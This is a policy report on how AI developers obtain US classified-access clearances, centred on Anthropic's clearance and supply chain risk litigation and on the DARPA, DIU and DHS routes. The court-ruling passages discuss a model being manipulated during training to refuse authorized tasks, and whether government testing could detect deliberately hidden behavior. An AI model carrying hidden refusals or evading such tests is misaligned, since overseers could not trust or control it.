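The July 2025 agreement cannot have been the original basis for sponsorship. Anthropic described it as a prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of deal that falls outside the usual procurement rules but can support a clearance. However, Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that it already had a facility clearance, and 18 months of vetting that began in July 2025 would have lasted until January 2027. The vetting must therefore have begun by about September 2024.

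In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic says it has supported the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified networks. Either a government agency or a cleared partner such as Palantir could have sponsored it for a facility clearance.

Eighteen months is about 78 weeks, nearly twice the 40 weeks that MITRE gives as a minimum for reviewing foreign interests and agreeing on safeguards. The reason the clearance took this long is not public. Possible causes are foreign investors, Top Secret investigations of company leaders and returned paperwork. One case doesn't show that 18 months is typical, but other developers would be unwise to promise a customer that they will be cleared in only a few weeks.

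### Why did Anthropic need access?

Anthropic's staff can't see what users type into Claude on the Department's classified systems. The court found that staff also can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is in use there. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. This arrangement closely resembles that of the Army chatbot on the Secret network, whose developer didn't need a clearance.

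Anthropic therefore probably needed access for other work, such as developing and testing models before deployment. The Department and third-party cloud providers test each new model, and Anthropic responds to their feedback. If that feedback includes classified examples, the engineers who read it need clearances. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than its commercial models do, and its engineers may have needed to see some of that material to do this well.

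Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave some support for this explanation in a sworn statement. AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals* reports that he said Anthropic was, "to my knowledge", the only AI company whose cleared staff had built models for classified use. This is a second-hand report of an interested party's claim, and Ramasamy may not know what his competitors do. Even if he was right, a competitor could hold a facility clearance without using cleared staff to build its models.

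Anthropic was still hiring for its clearance program in August 2026, according to a job board's copy of its posting. The role involved managing staff clearances for both SCI and ordinary classified work and serving as backup for the facility security officer (FSO). The posting suggests that some employees have access to SCI or are expected to need it, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic can store classified material in its own offices.

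### OpenAI

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers" to help the government, along with cleared safety and alignment researchers. The deal, reached on February 27, is to provide models in classified environments through the cloud. OpenAI runs the safety software itself, including classifiers that check for prohibited uses.

This arrangement gives OpenAI's staff a much clearer need for access than Anthropic's staff have after deployment. An engineer who investigates why a classifier blocked a Secret prompt will probably have to read the prompt. OpenAI would normally need a facility clearance for this, so it very likely has one. That isn't established, though, because its announcement doesn't mention a clearance and some government arrangements can give individuals access by other routes.

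An undated OpenAI job posting for a *Personnel Security Specialist* adds to the evidence that the company has its own facility clearance. The specialist would manage clearances, briefings and visits for employees who work on classified programs, help with self-inspections, and keep records in several government databases. One of these is the National Industrial Security System, DCSA's online system for facility clearances. A company that only sold software to a cleared integrator would have little reason to keep records there.

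OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* advertises a job running security for SCI and special access programs. The duties include NISPOM compliance, federal inspections, communications security and helping build and accredit secure facilities. The posting mentions sites in San Francisco and Washington, DC, so OpenAI appears to want its own classified space instead of relying entirely on government premises. The posting doesn't specify whether any of that space is already accredited.

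The postings are consistent with a company that already holds a clearance, but a company still going through the process would also need these specialists. They don't show whether OpenAI itself or a subsidiary would hold the clearance. The advertised salary ranges give some idea of the cost, since these two jobs alone add up to between $329,000 and $450,000 a year before equity, benefits or construction.

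### Google, Microsoft, xAI, Reflection AI and Meta

In May 2026 the Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies for AI on classified networks. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Signs Classified AI Contracts with 7 Companies, Quietly Drops Anthropic* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the start-up Reflection AI. It says joining the list requires months of vetting but doesn't specify whether officials vet the company, its employees or its software.

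The list is therefore weak evidence that a company on it has a facility clearance. Reflection AI, for example, might not need one if it only supplies a model for others to run. Determining whether a company has been cleared would require the security terms of its agreement, or a statement from the Department or the company.

News reports can obscure this distinction. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials said xAI and OpenAI's ChatGPT had been "cleared for use in classified systems". That phrase describes approval of AI systems, not a facility clearance for xAI.

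xAI is part of SpaceX, but a clearance for SpaceX would not automatically cover xAI if xAI is a separate legal entity. If xAI is a division of SpaceX, its staff could work under SpaceX's clearance, provided they have individual clearances and a need to know.

Google and Microsoft raise a similar question because both have large cloud businesses as well as AI research teams. If a cloud subsidiary holds a clearance and its staff run a model on a classified network, the researchers who trained the model might still work for an uncleared parent and have no access to the results. Describing the whole developer as cleared would then be misleading.

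Meta isn't among the seven companies, but its absence is weak evidence of whether it has been cleared. Meta has publicly released the weights of several models, so a cleared contractor could run one on a classified network without help from Meta's staff.

### How a facility clearance ends

A company can lose its clearance without doing anything wrong. Section 117.9(n) of the regulation provides for administrative termination when a company no longer needs access to classified information, and for revocation when it becomes ineligible for other reasons.

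Alder, the hypothetical company, has six cleared engineers at an Army base. If the Army ends the contract and Alder has no other classified work, DCSA can terminate Alder's clearance administratively. To return to the program later, Alder would need a sponsor with a new requirement for access. If Alder refused to cooperate with a security review, DCSA could revoke its clearance even if the Army still wanted the engineers.

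The difference would matter if Alder later sought another clearance. A revocation would raise questions about whether the company had fixed the original problem, whereas a lapse in classified work doesn't suggest that a company is untrustworthy. A developer that wants to stay in the program therefore has a reason to keep at least one agreement, however small, that requires access.

### The supply chain dispute

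In 2026 the Department of Defense tried to exclude Anthropic, which held a Top Secret facility clearance. The dispute began with negotiations in fall 2025 over putting Anthropic's model, Claude, on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. Officials wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

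On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. His department followed with formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
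|---|---|---|
| What the law allows | Excluding a supplier from work on the Department's national security systems | Excluding a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for covered technology, including software |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
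| Main ruling | August 27: held the designation unlawful | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The California case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's announcement. A preliminary injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred the Department from "implementing, applying, or enforcing" Hegseth's announcement in any way while the case continued. The injunction didn't require the Department to buy from Anthropic or prevent it from lawfully choosing another supplier. The government appealed in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

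In August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, partly because officials had largely abandoned their claim that the company had a "backdoor" into deployed models. DCSA had granted Anthropic's clearance while the company's restrictions on military use were in force, and the court treated this as evidence against the idea that those restrictions made it a security threat.

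A month later, the Washington appeals court accepted a different version of the government's argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorized tasks, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic's lack of access after deployment doesn't fully answer this concern, because the company could still influence a model's behavior during training. Anthropic replies that the government tests every model before using it, but this is reassuring only as far as the tests could detect deliberately hidden behavior.

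The September ruling lets the Department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in defense work. It doesn't reverse the California judgment, which concerns a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

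### Does exclusion cancel a clearance?

Under § 4713, the Department can exclude a company from a contract or subcontract, or find that it isn't a responsible supplier, but neither action in itself cancels the company's facility clearance. The supply chain laws control what the Department can buy and from whom, while the NISPOM controls which companies can have access to classified information. Likewise, holding a clearance doesn't entitle a company to a contract.

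Anthropic's March 9 complaint shows that a company could keep its facility clearance after being designated, at least for a few days. Five days after receiving notice of the designations, Anthropic told the California court that the Department had continued to maintain the company's facility clearance and that its employees' clearances also "remain in place today".

The government can trust a company with Top Secret information and also call it a threat to national security without contradicting itself, because the two decisions can concern different risks. DCSA assesses whether a company can protect secrets and is free from disqualifying foreign influence. It doesn't certify that the company's AI model will do what the military wants, so a company that protects every secret could still supply a model designed to refuse certain orders.

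The risks are not completely separate, though. A cleared company must pose no unacceptable risk to national security, and a sponsoring agency is supposed to tell DCSA about any ban on government contracts. DCSA could therefore treat the facts behind a supply chain designation as a reason to review Anthropic's clearance. Anthropic made a related argument, that DCSA could not have granted the clearance if the government had already found a supply chain risk. If the Department sincerely believed that Anthropic might sabotage military systems, it is unclear why it left the clearance in place. There may have been a delay between offices, or the Department may have judged that the clearance created no additional danger.

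Anthropic's designation and its clearance decision are legally distinct, but DCSA, the agency that decides on the clearance, is part of the Department of Defense and is overseen by the Secretary who designated the company.

### Could Anthropic lose its need for access?

The more likely threat to Anthropic's clearance is a lack of classified work. The Department has canceled the agreement worth up to $200 million and told its contractors not to use Anthropic's products on defense contracts. If Anthropic's access depended entirely on that work, DCSA could terminate the clearance administratively without finding that Anthropic had mishandled classified information.

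This may not have happened immediately. Hegseth's February announcement required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months during the transition, and some of that work may have required cleared staff. Work for an agency outside the Department could also create a need for access, but in March the president's order threatened that work too. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The California rulings don't decide the clearance, but they affect it by removing a government-wide ban that could have ended Anthropic's need for access altogether.

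Some agencies have continued to show interest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, even though the NSA is part of the Department of Defense. The California court also noted that Anthropic was in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use Mythos. This interest doesn't establish a need for access, because the agencies could be running the model without Anthropic's help.

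The March injunction might not have prevented an administrative termination. It left the Department free to take any lawful action available before the dispute, presumably including ending a clearance that a company no longer needed. Anthropic could argue that the Department created the lack of need through unlawful retaliation, but that argument would be harder to make about work lost under § 4713 while the September ruling stands.

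It is not publicly known whether Anthropic still holds its clearance in December 2026. The March complaint stated that the clearance was in force, and the August job posting suggests that the company was still running a clearance program. If DCSA did end the clearance for lack of need, Anthropic would have to find a new sponsor. The Department's exclusion would make it difficult to find one for defense work, so the most likely sponsor would be an agency outside the Department with its own classified project.

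## Can a company be sponsored before it has classified work?

An agency can sponsor a company that has no classified work by signing an agreement that requires the company to have access to classified information. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, did this for 19 companies in a pilot called BRIDGES, which ended in 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the department's office for adopting commercial technology, is setting up a similar program. Companies in both programs must still need access, and they meet that requirement because their work includes classified discussions.

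### How BRIDGES worked

BRIDGES stands for Bringing Classified Innovation to Defense and Government Systems. When DARPA (2022) announced the pilot, its program manager, Greg Kuperman, said the government was unable to use the talent at many small companies to solve classified problems. The solicitation, DARPA's *Bringing Classified Innovation to Defense and Government Systems (BRIDGES)* (2023), and a web page of questions and answers, DARPA's *BRIDGES*, describe how a company joined:

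1. DARPA published an unclassified description of a topic that interested the Defense Department.
2. The company sent a proposal of up to four pages explaining the problem, its new ideas and why it could succeed.
3. DARPA judged the proposal on its own merits, not against other proposals, and aimed to reply within 20 business days.
4. The company joined a consortium, and DARPA added it to a research agreement that covered all the members.
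5. DARPA added the company to the consortium's DD Form 254 and sent the form to DCSA with a sponsorship request.

DARPA expected the fourth step to take no more than a couple of days, because it only had to amend an existing agreement.

Members agreed to attend quarterly classified meetings, discuss problems with officials, write classified white papers and compete for classified contracts, but they didn't have to build anything. These activities required access to classified information, so the agreement met the regulation's definition of a classified contract. DARPA didn't let members use the agreement or its DD Form 254 for other projects.

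Each member received $50,000 a year, which it had to match with its own money. Members could use MITRE's classified workspaces in Massachusetts and Virginia. Their staff could discuss information up to Top Secret, including SCI and special access programs, depending on their personal clearances. Members kept the rights to any intellectual property they developed. MITRE led the consortium, handled the payments and recommended earlier sponsorship in its 2025 study, so it isn't a neutral judge of the idea.

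The pilot was open to small businesses and "nontraditional defense contractors". A company of any size is nontraditional if, for at least a year, it has had no defense contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the government's cost accounting standards. DARPA mostly described BRIDGES as a program for small companies, but SpaceWar reproduces a DARPA call for antenna ideas that refers to untapped talent in "small and large commercial companies".

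### What happened to the 19 companies

DARPA held the last consortium meeting in July 2025. The 19 companies' clearances were to stay in effect through September 2026, a year after the pilot closed, according to Chang in *DARPA's BRIDGES Program Offers Pathfinder for Acquisition Innovation*, an article from the Space Force's acquisition command. A company had to win other classified work to keep its clearance after BRIDGES.

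It isn't publicly known how many of them did, or how many clearances DCSA has ended since September. A company that won a classified contract in time could have kept its clearance, because the current eCFR text sets no fixed expiry date. A company without such a contract would have had little basis for keeping its clearance, although DCSA must consult the agencies concerned before ending one for lack of need.

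The extra year may reflect DCSA's usual practice. MITRE found a government training guide that recommends ending a clearance after 12 months without classified work or bidding, though the guide cites no authority for that period. DCSA's staff don't seem to apply the 12-month limit consistently. One interviewee said some representatives allow a company more time, while others give it 30 days' notice.

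Some members had little time to benefit from the pilot. SpaceNews reported in July 2024 that DARPA had selected Scout Space, a Virginia company that makes satellite software and sensors. DARPA estimated that a Secret facility clearance would take four to six months and that a higher one would take longer. If Scout's clearance had taken six months, it would have arrived around January 2025, about half a year before the last meeting. If it had taken 18 months, as Anthropic's Top Secret clearance did, Scout would have missed every meeting that required it to have its own clearance.

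The pilot therefore shows that an agency can create a need for access by agreement, but it does not show that this leads to useful classified work. Counting the members that won contracts would help, but DARPA chose companies that already looked promising, so some might have won contracts anyway. A better test would compare members with similar applicants that DARPA turned down.

Colonel Tim Trimailo, who directs the Space Force's commercial space office, told Chang that he wanted to replicate BRIDGES there.

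### DIU's Bridge Program

DIU's Bridge Program has a similar name to DARPA's pilot but is separate from it. DIU launched the program in August 2026 to help commercial technology move from prototype to military use. DefenseScoop's *DIU tries to transition tech to the frontlines faster* reports that the unit's director, Owen West, set three goals for the first year: open shared classified sites nationwide, halve the time for cybersecurity approvals, and provide faster testing.

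*DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes the program's sponsorship plan, which its head, Sarah Pearson, announced on September 10. DIU would invite companies in one area of technology to apply for low-cost prototype contracts. A company would share information about its capabilities, perhaps a product roadmap, and DIU would take it through the facility clearance process. If DCSA approved the company, DIU would "hold the clearance" for a period of years.

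Pearson wouldn't specify the period but said it would probably be more than one year and the same for every company. She also wanted simple criteria, so that any company meeting them would get a clearance if DCSA agreed.

The phrase "hold the clearance" could mislead, because under the regulation the clearance belongs to the company and DCSA decides whether to grant it. Pearson presumably means that DIU would remain the company's sponsor and keep a contract in place that requires access. This could give the company a few years to look for classified work.

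A product roadmap alone would be a weak basis for sponsorship, because a company can write one without seeing anything classified. The contract would also have to require classified work. Vincent reports that DIU wants the companies to join classified conversations about what the military needs, which would make the arrangement much more like BRIDGES.

### Has DIU's solicitation appeared?

DIU has probably published the solicitation that Pearson announced. In late October 2026, DIU's *Work With Us* page described a Bridge Program solicitation called Classified Access to Address Critical Technologies (CLASS ACT), meant to increase the number of nontraditional companies with Top Secret clearances. DIU doesn't explicitly link it to Pearson's announcement, but the purpose and the program match.

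The solicitation covers one topic, countering unmanned systems at sea. DIU's page showed no open opportunities under the Bridge Program at the time, so the application period had probably closed. DIU refers applicants to SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for the full instructions. The page does not list the length of sponsorship, the value of the contracts or the number of places.

The page's one strict condition is that all of a company's key management personnel must be US citizens. Read literally, this would rule out a company with a foreign director even if DCSA would ordinarily let the company exclude that director from classified information. DARPA likewise told BRIDGES applicants that all their key managers would have to prove US citizenship, and warned that foreign ownership could delay or prevent a clearance.

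### DCSA's faster process for startups

DCSA has developed a "rapid" clearance process for startups with venture capital funding. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said in September 2026 that the time to clear these companies had fallen by "5-to-6X", Vincent reports. He said DCSA now works on requirements for facilities, personnel and infrastructure at the same time instead of one after another. The agency also uses AI and automation to sort and review cases.

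Moore's figure is hard to interpret without knowing the original processing time. Two possible starting points give very different results:

- If clearances used to take 18 months, as Anthropic's did, they would now take between 3 and 3.6 months.
- If they took four to six months, DARPA's estimate for a Secret clearance, they would now take about three to five weeks.

The second result, three to five weeks, looks too fast for a final clearance. DARPA estimated that a full Secret clearance for one person takes about three months, and a company can't get a final clearance until its essential leaders have theirs. That timing would be more plausible for an interim clearance, or for a company whose leaders already hold clearances.

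Moore may also have been measuring more than the facility clearance itself. He mentioned infrastructure, which suggests that the total could include the time needed to get a secure workspace. Judging the claim would require the old and new averages, the number of companies, the clearance levels and whether interim clearances count. Even if the improvement is real, a large company with complicated foreign investments might not see the same gain.

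### Shared classified workspaces

A cleared company still needs somewhere to read classified documents. Building a secure room is a large expense for a company that has no classified revenue, so the government is supporting shared ones. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) calls this "classified infrastructure as a service". Companies would use shared secure rooms, computers and support staff as needed.

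DIU's *Bridge Program* page describes plans for sites in more than a dozen cities. By August 2026, DIU had contracted for privately owned sites in nine states, including California, Texas and New York, according to DefenseScoop. In September, the workspace provider Nooks (2026) announced a four-year DIU contract to expand its service nationwide. For now, only companies that already work with DIU can use the Bridge Program's services.

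The Defense Department's network of about 50 mobile SCIFs is a separate project. Burkhart and colleagues report that the department will put them at military bases and places such as APEX Accelerators, which advise businesses on government contracts. The department hasn't decided whether companies will have to pay to use them. The lawyers emphasize that access to a mobile SCIF doesn't give a company a clearance.

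The idea of sharing classified space is older than these projects. *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that approving rooms for individual customers and contracts wastes time and money. It notes that Congress supported shared spaces in defense and intelligence laws for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, with little result. It presents shared spaces partly as a way to bring AI into national security work sooner.

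MITRE warns that if shared space is scarce, providers could end up "picking winners" by renting it to the highest bidders. A well-funded AI developer could outbid the small companies that these projects are supposed to help. Agencies also need to accept one another's approvals of secure rooms. MITRE found that Defense Department policy already requires this but that the department's offices often don't comply.

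A frontier developer could use a shared room for briefings, proposals and small tests, but it would probably need a dedicated site or a government site to train a large model on classified data.

### Limited clearances for one purpose

Section 117.9(m) of the regulation lets an agency request a limited clearance for one narrow purpose, which can be a contract, an agreement or a "circumstance". This clearance is separate from the one for companies with unresolved foreign influence.

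The agency must show a compelling need, formally accept the risk, and tell DCSA why the clearance should be limited. DCSA can set conditions that apply to all the company's staff, including US citizens. DCSA confirms the clearance only to the agency that requested it, so the company can't use it to show another agency that it is cleared. The clearance ends when the requesting agency no longer needs it.

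A company seeking a limited clearance must still pass the normal eligibility tests, so preparing the application could take about as long as it would for an ordinary clearance. A limited clearance mainly benefits the agency, which can work with the company on one problem without making it eligible for other classified work.

Suppose an intelligence agency learns how a foreign government plans to break into an AI developer's computers. The agency wants the developer's security team to see the classified evidence, search the company's logs and report back. A written agreement to do this would give the agency a reasonable case for a limited clearance. The case would be weaker if the agency only wanted to warn the developer, because the developer would then be doing no work for the government. If the warning were urgent, the agency might do better to use one of the separate arrangements for giving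 individuals access without clearing their employer.

### Would these routes work for a large AI developer?

Suppose Cedar is a US frontier AI developer with thousands of employees, several foreign investors and no classified work. Its size alone does not exclude it from any of these routes, but some suit it better than others.

| Route | Could Cedar qualify? | Who might sponsor it? | What could it see? |
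|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGES | It could have met the definition of a nontraditional contractor, but the pilot has closed | DARPA, if Cedar had matched a topic | Information related to that topic |
| CLASS ACT | Possibly, if all its key managers are US citizens | DIU, if Cedar could help counter unmanned systems at sea | Probably discussions about that problem |
| Limited clearance | Yes, if it meets the normal eligibility tests | Any agency with a compelling need for Cedar's help | That agency's information, for one purpose |
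| Classified research agreement | Yes, under the ordinary rules | An agency or laboratory that wants to work with Cedar | Information needed for the research |

Cedar would count as nontraditional if it had never had a defense contract. It might also qualify if it had worked under other transaction agreements, because these can exempt a company from the cost accounting rules. The $50,000 from BRIDGES would have been trivial for a company of Cedar's size, but the sponsorship and the chance to talk to officials would have been useful.

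CLASS ACT is a poor fit unless Cedar has a specific idea for naval defense, such as a model that combines radar and camera data to identify hostile drone boats. A general-purpose chatbot would be less convincing. DIU would also have to decide whether to give a place to a company that could find a sponsor elsewhere, especially since officials have described the program as help for startups.

Cedar's best route is probably a research agreement with a military laboratory, as in the earlier example of testing a model on Secret sensor data. The agreement would rely on the same legal principle as BRIDGES but wouldn't require a special program. The laboratory would still have to explain why its own staff or a cleared contractor couldn't do the work.

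None of these agreements would give Cedar general access to classified information about AI. If the laboratory sponsored it to study sensor data, its staff would need a separate reason to know before they could read intelligence about foreign AI companies or attacks on American ones.

### Is early sponsorship worth the cost?

The case for early sponsorship is that companies can't offer good solutions to problems they aren't allowed to hear about. Tim Lockhart, a technical adviser to DARPA, told Chang that BRIDGES aimed to get talented people cleared "before we actually need them cleared". Early sponsorship could shorten the wait after a contract is awarded and reduce the advantage of companies that already have clearances. It could also help an agency rule out technology that won't work for its problem before committing to a large contract.

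A small program adds little work for DCSA. The number of companies in BRIDGES, 19, is less than 2 percent of the number of facility clearances DCSA issued in fiscal year 2025. But if DIU sponsored 100 companies a year, the number of new clearances would rise by about 9 percent. CLASS ACT's Top Secret clearances would also require more extensive investigations of company leaders. Each company would then need security reviews, and DCSA is already far behind on those.

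BRIDGES limited the added risk of leaks by offering members workspaces at MITRE's sites and restricting discussions to particular topics. A program that encouraged every company to store classified material in its own offices would create more places to protect.

A larger program could also weaken the requirement that a company need access to classified information. Contractors may not build up a "cache" of cleared employees. That rule applies only to individuals, but DIU's aim of having more cleared companies available is similar to building such a cache. If companies signed agreements and then did almost no classified work, they would have little actual need for access. DARPA reduced this problem by requiring companies to participate actively to remain members.

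Some clearances will lapse unused, and a company that finds a contract a year later may have to repeat much of the process. MITRE recommends letting companies keep their eligibility for five years after their last classified work. This would avoid some repeat applications, but DCSA would have to track changes in the ownership and leadership of companies that had no current need for access to classified information.

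Early sponsorship makes the most sense when an agency has a real problem to discuss and expects to need the company within a year or two. A frontier developer could fit that description, particularly if its foreign investments are likely to slow the clearance process. The agency should still be able to name the classified information the developer needs and explain how the developer will use it. If it can't, it would do better to start with unclassified research and sponsor the company once a specific need emerges.

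## Can company staff get classified access without a contractor clearance?

Yes, a federal agency can give an individual access to classified information even if their employer has no facility clearance. The Department of Homeland Security does this for people who help protect critical infrastructure, and the Department of Energy issues permits to companies that need nuclear data for their own business. These routes are poor substitutes for a facility clearance if a company wants to do classified work for the government. A developer that only supplies a model for classified testing may not need any of them.

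| Route | Who starts it | Usual level | Is the company assessed? | Can it keep material on its premises? | In use in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency-designated access | The agency that wants to share | The regulation sets no limit | No | Not through this route | The power is in force, but its use is hard to measure |
| Homeland Security clearance for individuals | A federal employee | Secret | Not for the clearance itself | Only with separate NISP approval | Yes |
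| Homeland Security program for critical infrastructure companies | A federal employee nominates the staff | The regulation doesn't state one | Yes | Possibly, under Homeland Security's oversight | The rules are in force, but the scale is unclear |
| Energy access permit | The company | Confidential or Secret | Yes | Yes, with approval of the site | The rules are in force, but recent permits are unconfirmed |

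### Access granted by an agency

Section 117.2(b)(1) of the NISPOM leaves agencies free to give classified access to "any individual designated by them". This access is outside the NISP, so the person's employer doesn't need a sponsor, cleared leaders or a review of its foreign investors.

The paragraph preserves powers that agencies already have under the Atomic Energy Act and the executive orders on classification and personnel security. It doesn't waive the usual conditions for individuals, so the agency would normally still have to find the person eligible, obtain a signed nondisclosure agreement and confirm a need to know.

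An intelligence agency might want to warn Cedar, the hypothetical developer with no classified work, of a planned break-in. Instead of requesting a limited clearance for the company, the agency could clear Cedar's head of security and brief her in a government building. She couldn't take classified notes back to her office or repeat the details to her uncleared team, so the briefing would be useful to Cedar only if it helped her make decisions herself or came with an unclassified version she could pass on.

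This would be a poor way to staff a government project. An agreement that required Cedar's engineers to have access would be a classified contract. The regulation has no detailed test for distinguishing a briefing from contract work, but if Cedar's engineers repaired a classified system during a series of meetings, the agency would have trouble defending a claim that the meetings were briefings.

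In an emergency, an agency head can authorize disclosure of classified information to people who aren't otherwise eligible, if it is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. An agency could use this authority to warn a company before any of its staff had been cleared. The agency head would have to decide whether a planned theft of an AI model was serious enough to qualify.

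An AI researcher could also become a paid consultant to a cleared contractor, which can request a clearance for her. Her main employer could remain uncleared, but she couldn't share what she learned with her colleagues there, and she would still be working within the ordinary contractor system.

### Homeland Security's clearances for individuals

President Obama's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) created a program for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector bodies. In the private sector, it covers owners and operators of critical infrastructure, employees who protect that infrastructure, and outside experts who assist the government. The Department of Homeland Security's classification rules, in 6 CFR part 7, apply to people outside government whom the department clears under this order. The department last overhauled those rules in July 2014, according to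 the Federal Register.

A person can't apply directly. According to CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, a 2023 filing by Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the process works like this:

1. A federal employee nominates the person and explains in writing why the person needs a clearance.
2. The head of the nominator's division approves the request.
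3. A security specialist collects the person's Social Security number and date and place of birth.
4. The person completes the government's online security questionnaire, and the background investigation begins.

An older filing, the Department of Homeland Security's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*, lists the department's protective security advisors and industry liaisons among the officials who could nominate people. A developer using this route would therefore need a relationship with an official able to nominate its staff, much as a company seeking a facility clearance needs a sponsor.

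The order normally limits these clearances to Secret. The Department of Homeland Security's *Classified National Security Information Program* (2012), the directive that puts the order into practice, allows Top Secret access case by case. A person might qualify by having special expertise, for example, or by belonging to a federal working group that needs the access. Before requesting Top Secret or SCI access, the agency should check that the person will stay with the activity for at least a year after being cleared. People can see SCI only in an accredited room under federal control. All of them must be US citizens.

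The clearance process examines the individual, not the company. But each private-sector participant must sign a statement accepting that protecting classified information comes before loyalty to the company. If Cedar's uncleared chief executive pressed the head of security for details of her briefing, she would have to refuse and report the pressure.

### Why the company still can't store documents

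A company needs more than a cleared employee to store classified documents at its office. Under Obama's order, private premises that store them must meet NISP standards, and the Department of Defense or another cognizant security agency must inspect the premises.

There is a narrow exception for secure telephones. The directive lets an agency install one, with its encryption device, at an uncleared company because this doesn't count as storing classified information. The conditions are fairly strict:

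- The head of the agency, or a delegate, must decide that the recipient needs a classified way to communicate.
- The phone can operate only up to Secret.
- The user must hold a final clearance of at least Secret and have signed the statement about company loyalty.
- The room must meet physical security standards.
- Homeland Security or another authorized agency must assess the risk, including foreign ownership at any level of the corporate group.

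If a company has foreign ownership, the National Security Agency has to decide whether installing a secure telephone there is acceptable. A developer with large foreign investors could therefore face a review of its ownership to get even one telephone. Once the telephone was installed, however, the developer's head of security could receive an urgent Secret warning without traveling to a government building.

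### Who can't use the individual program

The 2012 directive excludes companies that have or are seeking classified contracts, or are already eligible for a facility clearance, but it makes an exception for employees who have no connection with the classified contract. A cleared developer such as Anthropic could presumably have someone outside its government team cleared to discuss threats to its commercial data centers. It couldn't use the program to add engineers to a defense contract.

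The exclusion for companies "eligible" for a facility clearance shouldn't be read so literally that it covers almost any well-run American company, because that would defeat the purpose of the program. A company with no classified work has no need for access under the NISP and so isn't eligible. Cedar's staff could therefore qualify, provided Cedar wasn't using them to prepare a bid for classified work.

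### Is an AI developer critical infrastructure?

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists 16 designated sectors. None is specifically for AI, so a developer would probably have to qualify through an existing sector, most obviously information technology. The developer could point out that hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on its models, or that it runs large data centers.

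Under Obama's order, corporate owners and operators qualify if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that they are part of the nation's critical infrastructure. Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector is not enough by itself. It is unclear whether the Secretary has made this determination for any frontier AI developer.

However, an AI company's employees may not need their employer to have that status. The order also covers experts selected to help federal or state infrastructure agencies, and the U.S. Code lets the Secretary open the application process to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". If Homeland Security wanted a Cedar researcher to help judge how criminals might use AI against power companies, it could seek a clearance for her as an expert. It would still have to show that she needed classified information for that work, but it wouldn't have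 to treat Cedar as infrastructure.

A company's formal status as infrastructure could affect an employee's place in the clearance queue. A 2013 order told Homeland Security to speed up clearances for staff at infrastructure companies, giving priority to those where a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. An AI developer could argue that the theft of its most capable model would meet that standard, because the order counts harm to national security among those effects.

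### How active is the program?

The individual program is still running, but it is small. In 2023, CISA expected about 550 nominations a year, down from an earlier estimate of 660, and had the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees working on them. The number of clearances could be lower.

The latest evidence comes from the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). When the program's advisory committee met for 27 minutes in July 2026, nine seats for representatives from outside the federal government were vacant and CISA had no member. Homeland Security called the clearance process a significant and complex issue but left it for a later phase of the committee's work.

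A Homeland Security official also described a Texas police officer on a child exploitation task force whose clearance had been pending for eight months. One case doesn't establish a typical processing time, but it suggests that this route may not be quick for an AI developer, even though the company avoids the facility clearance process.

### Homeland Security's program for companies

In 2015, Executive Order 13691 made Homeland Security responsible for sharing classified cybersecurity information through a designated critical infrastructure protection program. The program's favorable findings about companies don't count as facility clearances.

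Section 117.22 of the NISPOM lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether participants are eligible for personnel clearances. The department oversees security and performs duties similar to those of a facility security officer (FSO). A participating developer might therefore not need to appoint its own FSO, although it would still have to cooperate with the department and follow the NISPOM.

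The Department of Homeland Security can inspect participating companies' facilities. Section 117.22 doesn't specifically address storage of classified information, but the department is a cognizant security agency, so it could presumably approve a site for storage under NISP standards. Approving only the company's employees wouldn't be enough to allow storage there.

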